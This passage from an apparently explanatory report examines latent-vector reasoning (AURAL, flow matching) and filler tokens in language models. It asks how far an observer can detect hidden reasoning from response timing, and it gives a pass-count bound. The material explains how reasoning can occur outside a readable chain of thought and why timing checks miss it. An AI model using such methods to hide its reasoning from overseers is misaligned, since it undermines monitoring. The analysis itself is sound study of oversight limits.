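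| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.6% | 55.5% | 54.3% |

AURAL scored higher than the version with written reasoning on six of eleven measures and lower on five. On the last two measures in the table, it scored slightly worse than the original model without reasoning. Most of these differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. On GPQA, AURAL's lead over written reasoning is about ten questions out of 546.

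AURAL had also trained on 683,000 examples that the original model had not seen, so the comparison with direct answers does not show how much the 0.036 seconds of latent reasoning contributed. A separate experiment shows the latent steps affect the answers. AURAL can choose among four types of continuation at each prediction. When the researchers forced it to try all four from the same point, the final answers differed on 39% of questions, compared with 14% when it made four random choices of the same type.

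Subtracting the reading time leaves 0.053 seconds before AURAL starts its answer. At the system's usual speed of 17 milliseconds per written token, that is enough time to write about three tokens. AURAL needed an average of 1.8 passes to reason, compared with 64 for the version with written reasoning.

Such a short interval would be very hard to detect over the internet. The difference between two timings of GPT-5.6 Sol has a standard deviation of about 0.6 seconds, so an observer would need roughly 500 pairs of requests for an average difference of 0.053 seconds to be twice its standard error.

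Total response time is even more misleading here. The original model did no separate reasoning, but it took over four times as long as AURAL on average because it wrote some very long answers. The broad measure of thinking time would be 1.33 seconds for the original model and 0.27 seconds for AURAL.

AURAL takes more latent steps on harder questions. On GPQA, the average rose from 13.3 at the middle of a five-point difficulty scale to 15.1 at the top. But the model produces the steps in batches of ten, so a question that needs 11 steps and one that needs 20 both take two passes, and even perfect timing could not distinguish them.

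*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes a system whose thinking time is an even weaker sign of a question's difficulty. The system starts with eight vectors of random noise and refines them together until they represent a line of reasoning. By default it takes 20 refinement steps for every question, so easy and hard questions get the same thinking time. On arithmetic problems, it reached 97% of the accuracy of a written chain of thought in a quarter of the time. This system and AURAL both use small models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights respectively, so their results don't establish that latent reasoning would work as well in the largest models.

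### Filler tokens

Models can also use tokens that contain no information about the problem. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed filler such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5" between a question and the space for its answer. In one problem, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to give 3da − 79. It must find that da is 81, then use that to get the answer, 164, without writing out any working. On problems of this kind, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 31% to 61%.

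The model apparently uses the extra positions as working space. Brauer and her co-authors could often recover intermediate results from the model's internal vectors at the dots. In another task, the model had to recall a fact and add a number to it. When the researchers replaced the stored keys and values at 100 dots with those from a different question, the model gave that question's answer 13% of the time. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens.

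Filler in the prompt adds little response time because the model processes it in parallel during prefill. At GPT-5.6 Sol's reading speed, 100 extra tokens would take about one millisecond, which an observer would subtract as reading time anyway. Filler that the model writes itself takes longer because each token needs its own decoding step. Kimi K2.5, another open model, could write its own filler when it had examples to follow. On the attempts where it produced the filler as instructed, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%. At 20 milliseconds per token, those dots would take half a second.

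An observer who timed the dots would therefore be right to suspect that the model was doing something useful, although reading them would reveal nothing. But the dots are not equivalent to 25 tokens of written reasoning. Brauer and her co-authors found that the model's computation over filler looked more like its ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a written derivation. Filler in the prompt lets the model compute more in parallel but does not make the network deeper.

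Filler does not always help, and when it does, extra computation may not be the only reason. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 leading models with 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the filler. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of words such as animals and colours reduced multiplication accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped using the required answer format. In one test of a related model, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so the model could not have been working on the question at those positions. Filler generally did not perform as well as a written chain of thought.

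### What a short thinking time rules out

A short thinking time limits the number of passes that a model can have made one after another:

maximum number of passes ≈ thinking time / shortest possible time per pass

If each pass takes at least 20 milliseconds, a model that thinks for 0.1 seconds can make at most five passes. This limit applies whether the passes produce written tokens, latent vectors or filler. It rules out a 64-token chain of thought, but not AURAL's two passes. The observer has to calculate the limit from the provider's fastest speed, since 750 tokens per second would allow 75 passes in the same 0.1 seconds. With speculative decoding, the model could produce more tokens than it makes passes.

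Whether a few passes amount to little reasoning depends on the task. An observer can test this by giving the model similar problems with reasoning switched off and asking for only the final answer. If accuracy falls sharply, the model probably needs its written steps for such problems, and a very fast response is good evidence that it did not do the usual work. If accuracy stays the same, as Vankov and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B on five of six tasks, the model may have done everything the problem required even when it responds quickly.

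The test is less reliable for a closed model, because the provider's "off" setting may stop only the written reasoning. A model that also reasons in vectors could keep its accuracy that way, and an observer could not distinguish those steps from ordinary computation by timing them.
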